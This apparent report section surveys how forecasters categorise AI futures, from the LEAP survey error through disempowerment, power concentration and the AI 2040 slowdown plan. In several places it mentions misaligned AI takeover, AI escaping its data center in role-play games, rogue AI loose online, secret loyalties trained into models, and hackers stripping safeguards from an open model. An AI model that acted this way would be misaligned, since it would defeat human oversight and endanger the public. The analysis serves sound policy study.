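In 2023 the Government Office for Science used five variables with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Officials tested each outcome against every other to cut the list to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This vote is a sensible way to choose workshop material, but it could exclude even a likely scenario for resembling another.

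For the 2026 edition, officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six variables: capability, distribution of access, security, adoption, labor displacement and global cooperation. "Slow Burn" scores 1 for capability, 3 for distribution, 4 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for displacement and 3 for cooperation. "Open Frontier" has the same capability score but a 5 for distribution, because freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best private ones. The scores show that two worlds with equally capable AI can differ in almost everything else, which a single label such as "slow progress" would hide.

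The Government Office for Science's five scenarios score six variables on five-point scales, which allow 15,625 possible profiles. The office says that the scenarios are "not mutually exclusive", that the real future will include elements of each, and that estimating their likelihoods is outside the scope of the work. Assigning a 20% probability to each of them is therefore a misuse. The scales can be used without the stories to divide the outcomes into categories that cover every possibility and don't overlap. For example, one category could be "capability of 4 or more and security of 2 or less", and the other "everything else".

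The five scenarios also follow the assumption that people will generally use AI more as it becomes more capable. Officials acknowledge that laws, habits or public distrust could instead keep very capable AI out of most workplaces, but none of the scenarios covers that outcome in full.

Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each variable and had a computer find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. This is more systematic than choosing scenarios by hand, but as Convergence Analysis points out, the result describes what experts believe. The scenarios will therefore miss any possibility that the experts all overlook.

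### Slow, moderate or rapid: a question that went wrong

A set of categories can look complete and still mislead almost everyone who reads the results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, runs a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the survey's first results, from 339 experts as well as proven forecasters and members of the public.

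One question offered three descriptions of what AI could do cheaply and reliably at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone used it that way. In the "slow" one, AI could write literature reviews like a capable PhD student and handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could make a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major-label release. Robots in some modern homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. Scientific breakthroughs would still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. In the "rapid" one, AI could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompete any human programmer and develop new cures for cancer on its own.

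The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. Within days a critic objected to the categories, and soon afterward to the percentages.

Bouchard (2025) complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the survey's slowest option assumed a great deal of progress. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no option that described their view, and such a high lower bound might have pulled everyone's answers upward. Bouchard would have made the lowest option a world of stagnation or modest improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an OECD scenario of this kind, "progress stalls", in which AI capabilities are largely unchanged in 2030.

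Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that panelists were choosing the *best match*, so a world slower than "slow" would still count as slow, and that more options would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Murphy added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard, in a comment on a later post, guessed that the slow scenario's capabilities had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

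That guess now looks wrong for programming. By February 2026, leading models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours, according to figures from the evaluator METR cited by the Government Office for Science. But the complaint about the categories doesn't depend on whether a stall was likely. Murphy is right that "best match" leaves no gap, since one of three descriptions will always be the closest. But the slow category then covers much more than its description, from a dead stop to a world just short of the midpoint between slow and moderate. A reader who sees 28% beside a paragraph about dishwasher-loading robots will take it as the chance of what that paragraph describes. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute and defended much of the question, agreed that it might have included an option for progress slower than all three.

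A worse problem was that the percentages were predicted shares of votes, not probabilities. The institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching the general level of AI progress". As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. In a simplified version of the argument, a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognize it. If it doesn't, 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is then:

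0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The panelist should answer 36%, although they believe rapid progress has a 23% chance. The two figures would match if the panelist expected everyone to choose "rapid" when it happened and nobody to choose it otherwise. The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Under squared error, which LEAP uses, the best answer is the average, 36%. If the penalty were the size of the miss, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

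Murphy first agreed to add the words "best matching" wherever the results appeared, but defended presenting them as probabilities. After further discussion with titotal, the institute corrected both the report and the announcement by early December 2025. In the corrected versions, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one.

Ezra Karger, another co-author of the report, defended the format, arguing that votes can be counted in 2030 whereas nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". Karger also thought the error made little difference to the report's five main findings, which rested on several kinds of evidence. titotal partly accepted both points, noting that this was one of 18 questions. titotal suggested asking people directly for their probabilities and then adding a question that can be scored.

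Correcting the wording couldn't fix the data, because some experts had probably given a probability and others a share of votes, and nobody can now tell which did which. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one panelist, an accomplished forecaster, admitted misreading it. The 23% and 28% are therefore weak evidence about how fast experts think AI will advance.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked clearer questions. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This is a single event with a threshold, so it either happens or it doesn't. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* kept the three scenarios of progress but reported the probability that each would "most closely match" the world in 2030.

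LEAP also uses an ordered scale for AI's impact on society, on which credit cards count as a technology of the decade and electricity as a technology of the century. A scale like this leaves few gaps. However, its top level, an impact comparable to the rise of humans, includes both utopia and extinction, so the scale doesn't distinguish between them.

### Seven categories for the year 2100

Suppose a forecaster is advising a government on who should control the most powerful AI systems and how much authority to give those systems. The forecaster first divides outcomes by whether any humans are alive at the end of 2100. If humans are alive, the decision also depends on who holds effective control and whether that arrangement can still be changed. Control has three possible values and changeability has two, which makes six categories, plus a seventh for extinction.

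"Effective control" needs a threshold. One test is to imagine that the general public, a small ruling group and the AI systems disagree about something fundamental, such as going to war or shutting down a powerful AI. Whoever would get their way within a year has control. The AI systems have control if no human institution could overrule them. If one could, control is broad when the public can lawfully remove the people who decide, and narrow otherwise. If the answer differs between regions, the forecaster uses the arrangement that the most people live under.

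An arrangement is "permanent" if a panel of experts in 2100 would give less than a 5% chance that control passes to a different kind of holder in the following century. A coup that replaces one junta with another doesn't count as a change. This is the weakest definition in the scheme because it depends on another forecast, which the panel would make in 2100.

The percentages below are invented for illustration.

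| Who holds effective control in 2100 | Permanent | Still changeable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broad public | 15% | 45% |
| Narrow group | 10% | 13% |
| AI systems | 8% | 4% |
| No one, because humans are extinct | 5% | – |

The seven figures add up to 100%, and the changeable categories account for 62%. This forecaster therefore thinks that who controls the future will probably still be undecided in 2100, a belief that a forecast limited to "doom or utopia" can't express.

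The table also gives this forecaster's p(doom) under each definition. The probability is 5% if doom means extinction, 13% if doom also includes permanent control by AI systems, and 23% if permanent control by a narrow group is added.

Futures from other people's schemes are useful for testing the categories. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of ten to twenty people holds power in the late 2020s. If the committee still holds power in 2100, control is narrow, and the forecaster only has to decide whether anyone could remove it. Preskill's cyborgs count as humans, and their implants don't indicate who is in charge. The digital people whom an AI sells to distant aliens, in Yudkowsky and Soares' story, are harder to classify. That future is extinction if only biological humans count as alive, but probably permanent AI control if digital people count too. Either rule will do, but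 the forecaster has to pick one before assigning the 5%.

Orion's Arm is even harder to classify. The AIs have left for other stars, and people on Earth govern themselves. But if the AIs came back and disagreed with them, the AIs would presumably win. Under the test above, this is AI control, even though people on Earth might not notice any sign of it. A forecaster who finds that absurd could count only AI systems that take part in decisions on Earth, but that would exclude a hidden superintelligence waiting to act, as in Paperclipalypse.

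AI-Fizzle fits into these categories because someone will be in control whether or not AI has much effect. The categories don't depend on AI's role, so the extinction category also includes extinction from a nuclear war in which AI played no part. If the government wants the risk from AI alone, the forecaster has to divide the 5% for extinction by cause.

The scheme also has gaps, because it records who is in charge but not how many people die or how well anyone lives. A plague might kill nine-tenths of humanity and leave the survivors with working democracies, and that future would fall in the same category as a century of peace and plenty. A public could also permanently lock in a foolish or cruel arrangement by majority vote. If that wasted most of humanity's potential, the 15% would include an existential catastrophe.

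The forecaster could fix this by adding a third variable, such as whether most people live well. That would turn seven categories into 13, each needing a definition and a probability. People also tend to give a category more probability once someone has split it into parts. Seven categories may be enough for a decision about who controls AI, but for a decision about preparing for plagues, the forecaster would do better to replace one of the two variables with the number of people who survive.

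## Describing intermediate futures and testing whether they last

In the invented forecast for 2100, worlds in which control could still change hands had a combined probability of 62%. An official who reads that figure will want to know what such a world would be like and what might end it. Many of these worlds are *intermediate futures*, outcomes that are neither existential catastrophe nor broad, lasting flourishing. They are hard to describe because the writer has to explain why the world stays there instead of moving toward one of the extremes.

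### What a description needs

A usable description covers the state of the world, the mechanism that holds it in place, the ways out, and how long it might last. During the Cold War, for example, two nuclear-armed blocs faced each other for about four decades, and neither attacked because each could destroy the other even after a surprise strike. People at the time could name several ways out, such as nuclear war or negotiated disarmament, but the standoff ended when the Soviet bloc collapsed, which few experts had predicted. A list of ways out should therefore leave room for some that nobody has thought of.

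Writers most often leave out the mechanism that keeps a future stable. "Governments keep AI under control" doesn't explain why that control lasts when somebody would gain by ending it. "A company whose AI injures people loses its license" gives a reason. Readers can then ask whether the rule would still work with better AI, since a future that is stable only because AI can't yet do some job will end once AI can do it.

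An *absorbing state* is a condition that is never left once entered. Extinction is the clearest case. A dictatorship might be another, but no one could confirm by observation that it would never end. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. A government deciding what to do this decade would treat a regime that lasts 10,000 years much like one that lasts forever, so an estimate of how long the regime would last is more useful to it than an argument about whether the regime would be permanent.

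How long an arrangement lasts can also change its category. A period in which AI systems run the world is an intermediate future if people take back control after 20 years. But if they never do, and most of humanity's potential goes to waste, the same arrangement was an existential catastrophe from the start.

### Slow diffusion under existing institutions

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today but people and organizations remain in control. In this world, a growing share of human work consists of telling AI systems what to do and checking on them, much as factory workers now monitor automated assembly lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can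 still have large effects. They leave out superintelligence because they consider the usual definition of it incoherent.

Their causal chain has several slow steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations restructure around them. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

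Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors were already treating. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and describe much weaker systems, so the history of electricity supports their case better.

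Regulation and self-interest keep this world stable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business. For example, the self-driving car company Cruise lost its license and fell behind the more careful Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that the same forces worked badly for social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product.

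*AI as Normal Technology* expects the transition to take decades but says little about how that period could end: "What comes after it? We do not know." It leaves out military AI because the subject involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defends the lack of dated scenarios by arguing that such forecasting makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. This is consistent with the paper's view that human choices could lead to radically different futures. But a forecaster who includes this world in a set of outcomes will have to add the ways it could end, starting with war.

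The main objection is that a slow start doesn't guarantee slow change later. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, puts more weight on AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI, so a better design can't remove them. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, and no improvement in AI would by itself reform the institutions responsible. The reply is weaker for a new company that relies on AI from the start and has no old habits to change.

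### Gradual loss of human influence

Narayanan and Kapoor think markets will punish companies that give AI too much freedom. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts instead that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to those that don't. Both predictions could come true at different times. While AI makes expensive mistakes, it pays to have people check its work. Once AI makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, the checking costs more than it saves. The slow-diffusion world could then become one in which humans have little influence, and no single event would mark the change.

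Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people, however imperfectly. People vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives rulers a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence as buyers.

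Governments would then need their citizens less. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies might resemble today's oil states, which can ignore their people because they don't depend on them for taxes. An automated army might obey an order to fire on a crowd that human soldiers could refuse. Culture would also lose a safeguard. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed people.

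Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on the state for income when it no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but make a shrinking share of the important decisions. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is an intermediate future as long as people can reverse it. Its early years might look reassuring, because in a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

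In this scenario, people stay disempowered because each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues call the result "effectively irreversible". They discuss possible ways out, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because the more value people give up to keep a limit, the more they gain by getting around it. They don't estimate how long relative disempowerment would last. Andrew Critch, whom they quote, thinks that if humanity goes down such a path, it will most likely give up control in the 2030s and die out in the 2040s, which would make the intermediate period about a decade long.

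### The reactions that gradual accounts leave out

People would have much to fight about if they lost control of the economy, the government and the army. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual accounts are implausible because they include so little of this conflict. Jedlička examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses, and objects that feedback in both only worsens the decline and never slows it. Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could make events branch.

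The first is interpretation. People act on what they believe AI is doing, whatever its actual effects. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the cause.

Such beliefs can lead some people to mobilize and others to mobilize against them. Jedlička imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over the use of AI.

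Path dependence and lock-in make early choices hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, with large financial consequences for the industry. Early decisions about whether to publish AI models or keep them private could have similarly lasting effects.

Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may cushion job losses better than the United States, and that the Chinese government can control both the use of AI and public discussion of it. These differences would make AI spread faster in some places than in others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe global disempowerment.

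The last group of mechanisms is psychological. In one study Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. People who become attached to AI companions may defend them politically. Others may experience *reactance*, the urge to restore a freedom they feel someone is taking away, and resist AI because it watches them or tells them what to do.

Jedlička's new concept, the *social singularity*, builds on these mechanisms. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development, such as an explosion in AI's abilities. A social singularity happens when people expect that threshold and react strongly enough to change how companies and governments develop, use or regulate AI. It can therefore come before a technological singularity and might even prevent one, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

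Jedlička acknowledges that the paper covers only selected mechanisms, gives no systematic procedure for turning them into scenarios, and leaves to future research the conditions under which each mechanism becomes decisive. Jedlička also acknowledges that the paper isn't a complete predictive model and that the timing of social upheavals is hard to foresee. Jedlička accepts that an AI takeover could happen regardless of public debate, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a sudden revolt.

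These are large gaps for anyone writing a forecast. The paper gives good reasons to add branches to a gradual scenario, but little help in deciding which branch is more likely. For example, attachment and reactance have opposite effects, and Jedlička doesn't estimate which is stronger. The historical cases are good evidence that people will resist but weak evidence that they will succeed, since, as Jedlička acknowledges, machine-breaking often had little lasting effect.

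Kulveit and colleagues also partly answer the question of whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that automated security forces might stop protests before they grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. A mass movement has far more leverage while the economy still needs workers and the army still needs soldiers. A scenario writer can add a branch in which such a movement forms, and state how much the government still depends on people at that point.

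### Lasting rule by a small group

Even if humans keep control of AI, almost all of them could also lose control of their own future. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen without a coup. In its fictional scenario, an American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. Rivals, including some in China, are only months behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers and security systems.

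By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's models predict that doing so would cause economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could openly take control of the council, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already draft most of its proposals, evaluate the options and filter the information that other members see.

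The economic steps resemble those in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the power ends up with the owners of AI. As machines replace workers, more income goes to the machines' owners, who can also carry out huge projects without persuading many others to help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and an AI workforce could do such work for a handful of leaders. The first company to automate AI research might gain a lead that nobody can close, and could then use it to take over institutions, buy influence, or make it hard for the public to understand what is happening.

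Past dictators eventually died, and they needed officials and soldiers who could desert them. AI might remove both limits. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by William MacAskill, lists AI-enforced institutions and the first immortal beings among the developments that could make early outcomes last for an extremely long time. He isn't confident that these developments will occur but considers them fairly likely within our lifetimes. 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems with a secret loyalty to one group could pass it on to the systems that replace them.

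The main objection is that power may stay distributed. 80,000 Hours concedes that self-improving AI might fizzle out and let competitors catch up, or that competition might give most people access to similarly good AI. Most powerful people today also have a reason to resist, since they could lose everything to a rival. And taking over one government isn't the same as ruling the world. These points make it less likely that a small group will gain such power, but they are little help in predicting how long its rule would last, so a forecaster should estimate the two separately.

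The number of ruling groups also affects how long their rule lasts. Growiec and Prettner describe a pressure to hand decisions to faster AI. Several competing oligarchies would face this pressure, and each might give its AI more authority until the AI was in charge. A single world government would have no outside rival, so it could more easily keep decisions in human hands.

### A severe disaster and the world after it

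A disaster is an event, so the description also has to cover the world that follows. The Centre for Future Generations does this in "Decentralised mayhem", an ending where hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download. As a precaution, OmniAI, the company that released the model, withheld the software that turns it into a reliable agent and made the safeguards difficult to remove by further training. But volunteers soon wrote their own agent software, and in December 2027 a research group broke the safeguards without making the model less capable.

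Attacks then spread faster than governments can respond, and leading powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. In 2028, NATO expands a cyber defense center into a round-the-clock operation, and an EU agency becomes a police force with emergency powers. The US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AI companies sell new defenses to small firms, which resent paying the industry that caused the problem. By mid-2029, the world has settled into constant vigilance.

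Nobody can recall the model, so continued spending on defense sustains this state. It could end well if defense became cheap, or badly if someone released a far more dangerous model. It could also become a different intermediate future if governments kept their emergency powers and used them against critics. The worst of the disaster lasts less than two years, but the vigilance might last for decades.

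The main objection to calling such a disaster recoverable is that society may not recover from the next one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one event sets off a catastrophe. But a disaster can also leave people better protected. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers to limit sudden falls. A scenario should therefore specify how much damage a shock does and whether the same shock would do more or less damage the second time.

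### How long the middle lasts and how it ends

Suppose, for illustration, that an intermediate state has a 2% chance each year of ending in catastrophe and a 1% chance of ending in flourishing, and that both endings are permanent. The state then has a 3% chance of ending each year, so it lasts about 33 years on average (1 ÷ 0.03) and has a 22% chance of lasting 50 years (0.97⁵⁰). Because catastrophe is twice as likely as flourishing each year, the state has a two-in-three chance of eventually ending in catastrophe.

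Now suppose institutions halve the yearly chance of catastrophe to 1%, for instance through a negotiated slowdown, and change nothing else.

| | 2% catastrophe, 1% flourishing | 1% catastrophe, 1% flourishing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average duration | 33 years | 50 years |
| Catastrophe within 50 years | 52% | 32% |
| Flourishing within 50 years | 26% | 32% |
| Still intermediate after 50 years | 22% | 36% |
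| Eventual catastrophe | 67% | 50% |

This world always reaches one of two endings, but the middle period still matters because what institutions do during it changes the chance of eventual catastrophe from 67% to 50%. A long middle period that seems manageable is also cause for worry. At a 2% yearly risk, most years pass without incident, but catastrophe is more likely than not within 50 years.

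The eventual split between flourishing and catastrophe depends only on the ratio of their yearly chances, while the average duration of the intermediate state depends on their sum. Doubling the chance of flourishing to 2%, and leaving the chance of catastrophe at 2%, would also make the split even, but the state would then last only 25 years on average. A policy can therefore make eventual flourishing more likely without prolonging the state, and a longer-lasting state doesn't necessarily make catastrophe less likely.

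Forecasters can also use the model to find inconsistencies in their forecasts. If every arrangement was changeable in 2030, the forecaster who gave 62% to changeable arrangements in 2100 was implying a yearly chance of permanent change, including extinction, of only about 0.7% from 2030 on. Anyone who believes both the 62% and a yearly chance of 3% has made a mistake.

If a model holds the yearly chance of leaving an intermediate state constant, the state is guaranteed to end eventually, however small that chance is, so the model can't serve as evidence that it will end. If the chance of leaving falls quickly enough, the state may never end. For example, if the chance starts at 3% and falls by a tenth of its value every year, the state has a 74% chance of lasting forever. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a short period of entrenchment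 turns into a longer one. Rulers might, for instance, use ten secure years to build the surveillance that secures the next fifty.

The chance of catastrophe can also rise while daily life stays the same. Growiec and Prettner consider a world in which people survive an AI takeover, but the risk of extinction grows until a random event wipes them out. Repeated disasters that wear down a society's defenses would have the same effect. In either case, 30 calm years would be poor evidence that the next 30 will be calm. The sudden revolt that Jedlička allows for would be even harder to fit into the model, because the yearly chance of change might stay near zero for decades and then jump.

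The forecaster may not know the total yearly chance of leaving the state. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is still 3%, but the probability that the state survives 50 years rises from 22% to 34%, because a state with a 1% yearly chance of ending often lasts that long. If the state does survive 50 years, the forecaster should be about 89% confident that the yearly chance was 1%.

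The example also has only one intermediate state, but the four cases above can lead into one another. Slow diffusion might lead to gradual disempowerment, or a cyber disaster might give a small group the emergency powers it needs to stay in charge. To include such routes, the forecaster needs to estimate the yearly probability of each move between states. With separate estimates, the forecaster could check, for example, whether a policy that reduces cyberattacks also makes a lasting dictatorship more likely.

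## Showing where institutions and human choices change the outcome

A model that gives an intermediate future a fixed chance of ending each year leaves out the decisions that could end it. A standoff between AI powers, for example, ends because someone signs a treaty, orders an attack or expels inspectors. A *choice point* is a place in a scenario where the outcome depends on a decision by identifiable people or institutions. Marking the choice points shows readers who could change the outcome, and when.

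### What to record at a choice point

The writer should record who decides, what options they have, what constrains them, and what follows from each option. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, contains an unusually explicit example. In it, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and in 2029 the president has to choose among five plans. Kokotajlo goes through them in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

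In Plan D, American companies race to superintelligence. In Plan C, the United States gives up part of its lead over China to gain a few months for safety work. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to lengthen that lead. Plan S is an international shutdown of frontier AI development. Plan A is a deal between the United States and China to slow down, which each side can verify.

The president can't choose Plan A alone, because China has to agree. In the short scenarios written for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. The choice between a race and a deal therefore depends on a smaller decision about whether to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers. A writer who reported only that talks broke down would leave out this decision, which an official could change.

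Two shortcuts hide the decisions that change a scenario's outcome. One is to treat politics as background, as in "amid rising tensions, the race continued", which makes the race look inevitable. The other is to treat politics as chance, as in "there is a 30% chance of a treaty". An investor may need only that figure, but a diplomat needs to know what the treaty depends on, which the figure doesn't show.

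The writer should also record the date by which the choice must be made. In the story, the deal comes in 2029, but Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so by his estimate the president may well face the choice too late. This is one reason he now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first. The benefits would start immediately, and China would take an American offer more seriously if American companies were already under limits. In many of the roughly 100 role-playing exercises the AI Futures Project has run, the players in charge reversed course after an incident such as an AI escaping from its data center, but by then it was usually too late.

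### Two forecasters who both say 10%

A risk estimate is hard to act on when it isn't linked to a choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives this as one reason decision-makers have underused forecasts. Someone who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance.

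Suppose two forecasters both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Both also give even odds of an international agreement to limit AI. The first thinks the risk is 1% with an agreement and 19% without one, and the second thinks it is 10% either way:

First: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% = 10%

Second: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 10% = 10%

Only the first forecaster thinks the agreement would change the risk. If diplomats could raise the chance of an agreement from 50% to 60%, the first forecaster's risk estimate would drop from 10% to 8.2%, while the second's would stay at 10%. In a survey that collected only total risk estimates, the two would appear to agree.

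The remedy is a *conditional forecast*, a probability given that a stated event or policy occurs. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different diplomatic strategies. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to choose the conditions, in which experts build a simplified network of forecasting questions about AI risk, selected for how informative they are. By that standard, a question about the agreement is very informative for the first forecaster, whose estimate would move by nine points whatever the answer, but uninformative for the second.

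A conditional forecast can still mislead, because governments don't sign agreements at random. In about four of the AI Futures Project's games, governments agreed to shut AI down and rebuild it safely because a rogue AI was already loose on the internet. Suppose an agreement always halves the risk, from 40% to 20% if a rogue AI is loose and from 10% to 5% if not. If governments sign only when one is loose, the risk is 20% with an agreement and 10% without, so the agreement looks harmful even though it halves the risk in both cases. To inform policy, the forecaster should therefore estimate how signing would change the risk if everything before it stayed the same.

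*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates in roughly this form for the plans in *AI 2040*. They come from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the six *AI 2040* authors, who assumes that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Lifland splits Plan C in two, depending on whether the government regulates or the leading company slows down by itself. The comparison omits Plan S. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting takeovers and great futures, assuming that no future counts as both.

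| Plan attempted | Misaligned AI takeover | Great future | Neither | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: verified slowdown | 28% | 42% | 30% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 55% | 25% | 20% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | 60% | 20% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 75% | 10% | 15% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. On these figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the overall risk of takeover by 4.7 points. Among futures that avoid takeover, about 58% are great under Plan A, compared with 40% under Plan D, so a forecast of takeover alone would miss part of Plan A's benefit.

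### The missing baseline

In February 2025, NASA estimated a 3.1% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032, though later observations nearly ruled that out. Astronomers could calculate this chance from the asteroid's orbit without guessing whether anyone would try to deflect it. Their estimate was the risk if people did nothing, so anyone proposing a deflection mission could have used it as a baseline for measuring the mission's benefit.

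AI has no such baseline, because people have to pay for the chips, run the training and give the system access to things it can damage. Kokotajlo says the D in Plan D stands for "do nothing" or "default", but the plan consists of detailed decisions that people could make differently. Companies put AIs in charge of research, and the government works with them to put AIs in charge of military tasks and to build robot factories. According to Hamamoto, the supplement also specifies that the companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Anything less would count as a worse "Plan E".

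The estimated benefit of a policy depends on the alternative it is compared with. On Lifland's figures, Plan A lowers the risk of takeover by 47 percentage points compared with racing, but by only 27 points compared with domestic regulation. A supporter could quote the larger number and an opponent the smaller one even if they agreed on the risk under each policy.

A forecaster can solve this by stating which policies the forecast assumes. One option is to assume that the laws and announced plans in place on a stated date continue unchanged. Another is to use a best guess about what governments will do, which is probably what most people's p(doom) reflects. The second baseline can be dangerously misread. Someone may put the risk at only 5% because they expect governments to react strongly to early accidents. If officials see the 5% and decide they don't need to react strongly, the risk will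 be higher than 5%. Forecasts conditional on rapid AI progress have a similar problem, because governments and companies partly decide how fast AI progresses.

### A recommendation in the form of a scenario

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A and follows it in its main story, in which the US president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders share many of the American worries about social disruption and loss of control, and that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both want to cheat.

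Verification starts with chips because they are hard to hide. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and most of the chips sit in enormous data centers that need their own power supplies. In the first year, owners and suppliers declare their large purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops. Existing models remain available to customers on computers fitted with devices that confirm nobody is using them for training. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Astral Codex Ten uses a slightly more cautious figure of 1.5%, and reports that the team calculated a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

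Research restarts in 2030, and nearly all of it is public. That openness helps companies in many countries catch up and makes it harder for anyone to train a hidden loyalty into a model. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and its developers pause there to study how to make more capable systems safe. The careful move to superintelligence comes in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

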